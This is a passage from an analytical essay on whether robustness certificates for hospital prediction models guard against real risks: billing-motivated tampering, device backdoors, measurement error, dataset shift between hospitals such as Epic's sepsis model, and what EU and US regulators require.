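Money is the most plausible motive for deliberate tampering. Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that hospitals and doctors already choose billing codes with payment in mind, and would have reason to adjust their inputs to any algorithm that approves claims. Insurers can have a similar motive. In 2023 Cigna paid $172 million to settle US government allegations that it had submitted inaccurate diagnosis codes to raise its Medicare payments, which depend on a formula that predicts patients' costs.

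These edits add or swap codes, as MedAttacker did, so a certificate for small changes to laboratory values does not cover them. Changing a model's lactate forecast also does not increase anyone's payment. The attackers with the clearest motive therefore target different models and make different kinds of edits from those in the PhysioNet experiment.

Someone with access to a device or the hospital network could change measurements directly. In January 2025, US authorities warned that a patient monitor made by Contec contained a backdoor and that an outsider might be able to control the monitor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said at the time that it knew of no incidents or injuries related to the backdoor.

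An attacker who controlled such a monitor could report a heart rate of 60 instead of 115 and would not need to stay within the certified radius of ε = 0.1, or 2 beats per minute. Range and consistency checks would catch some large changes, which gives an attacker a reason to make smaller ones, but these can still exceed the certified radius. Reporting 105 instead of 115 would pass almost any check, and that change is half a standard deviation, five times the certified radius.

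There seems to be no public case of someone altering a patient's measurements to fool a clinical prediction model. Criminals who break into hospital networks usually encrypt or steal records for ransom, which requires no knowledge of any model. Someone who wanted to harm a particular patient would also have simpler methods than searching for the worst combination of 300 small edits. On this evidence, deliberate attacks like those PGD simulates are improbable, and a hospital could reasonably refuse to accept less accurate forecasts to prevent them. However, the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit small enough to pass every check would leave little trace, and few hospitals would think to look for one after a wrong forecast.

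Defenders of certification can reply that the bound also covers unintentional errors, such as sensor drift or an analyser that reads slightly high. This is the better argument for using certificates in a hospital, but the radius should then match the instruments' measurement error. A radius of 0.1 is too small for sodium and potassium.

The worst case also greatly overstates the effect of ordinary error. If a forecast weights 100 readings equally and every reading is off by ε in the most harmful direction, the forecast moves ten times as far as it typically would if the same errors had random directions. Independent errors almost never line up like that. For random error, simulation gives a more relevant answer and takes little computation. A tester can make 10,000 copies of a patient's record, add realistic random errors to each, and run the model on them. If the alert decision never changes,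 the chance that such errors would change it is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

Simulation works less well when errors are related in ways the tester did not anticipate. For example, a miscalibrated analyser can shift all of a day's sodium results in the same direction. Once someone has thought of this fault, it is easy to test because the shift is a single number. Running the model at 81 shifts, from −4 to +4 mmol/L in steps of 0.1, would find most problems. A verifier could also treat the shift as one unknown, which should give tighter bounds than a separate range for each result and might make it feasible to certify the full 4 mmol/L. The box-shaped region in the published certificates is most useful when nobody knows which readings will be wrong together.

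### Different patients and changed practice

A certificate covers one record and small changes to it. Records from a new hospital differ from the training records by more than that, so certificates on the training records give no assurance about the new ones.

The PhysioNet records come from cardiac, medical, surgical and trauma units, but they exclude stays under 48 hours. A hospital that used the forecaster from admission would also apply it to patients who leave or die on the first day. The verifier could certify many of those patients' forecasts even if they were poor, because it proves only that small errors in the readings cannot make a forecast much worse.

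The test that Zeqiri and colleagues use allows more change when the original error is larger, so the certified share could rise at a hospital where the model forecasts badly. A hospital that monitored only that share might therefore mistake a failing model for an improving one. A fixed tolerance in clinical units, such as 0.5 mmol/L for lactate, would avoid this.

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction model was that of Epic's sepsis model, and small perturbations did not cause it. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. When Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold, it missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Ou and Li cite this study as a reason to measure the number of alerts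 as well as the AUC.

Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. For such a model there is no need for a trajectory graph or loose bounds. The largest change in the total from errors of up to ε in standardised measurements is

$$\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where w_j is the weight on measurement j. Anyone with the weights could have computed exact certificates for every patient. Even if the results had been excellent, the model would still have missed the same patients.

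Practice can also change within one hospital. If a hospital starts testing everyone's lactate every six hours, a test no longer shows that a doctor is worried, and a model that learned to treat the test as a warning sign may overestimate many patients' risk. The recorded values are all correct, so a certificate for changes in those values would not help, however large its radius. A certificate for added readings would also be of limited use, because it would cover a few extra tests in one record and not a new schedule for every patient.

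Recent results on sepsis prediction look much better than the Michigan ones, but they do not show that models transfer between hospitals. Ou and Li tested their model on four intensive-care cohorts. Its AUC was 0.939 on MIMIC-IV and 0.973 at a private hospital where 11 of the 31 input variables were unavailable. There, alerts were active for 1.9% of the hours of patients without sepsis, or about one hour in a two-day stay. Ou and Li used separate training data and a separate threshold for that hospital. On eICU, which pools records from many hospitals, the chosen threshold gave few false alarms but caught fewer patients with sepsis.

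Their results favour retraining a model at each site. For a certified model, that also means rerunning certified training and the verifier. A hospital would also have to decide how to handle variables it does not record. If it fills 11 missing variables with constants, the verifier can treat them as exact, which tightens the bounds and may raise the certified share even though the forecasts rest on less information.

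### What regulators ask for

In European product law, a certificate allows a medical device to be sold. An organisation called a notified body issues it after examining the device's documentation and the manufacturer's quality system. Unlike a robustness certificate, it does not bound how much a perturbation can change a model's output.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that must be assessed by an outside body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article also calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not set a perturbation radius or require a proof of robustness.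 The EU has postponed these duties, to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The US FDA's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices calls for a threat model, security testing and a list of software components. These threat models usually cover who can reach the device and its data, which is broader than the ε used in robustness research. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists attacks that alter a model's inputs or training data among the risks to consider, and recommends monitoring performance after release. Such monitoring addresses failures like the one in Michigan, which a robustness certificate does not. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires cybersecurity information for many connected devices.

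Two voluntary technical documents deal with proofs more directly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes attacks and defences in its report AI 100-2, most recently revised in 2025. The report covers formal verification and randomized smoothing as defences against altered inputs and discusses their drawbacks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps a manufacturer carry out and report such an analysis, but the manufacturer still has to choose the property to prove and the range of inputs.

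None of these documents requires a mathematical proof of robustness before clinical software can be sold. A manufacturer could still submit one as supporting evidence, for example to show resilience to measurement error under Article 15. Zeqiri and colleagues caution that their guarantees may not be enough for safety-critical uses and could give practitioners "a false sense of security". A reviewer would need to see the radius for each variable in clinical units, the inputs that the proof holds fixed, and the share of alert decisions near the threshold that remain uncertain. They would also need to judge whether the radii are large enough. US rules give a figure of 4 mmol/L for judging a laboratory's sodium test, but there is no equivalent figure for a model that uses the result.
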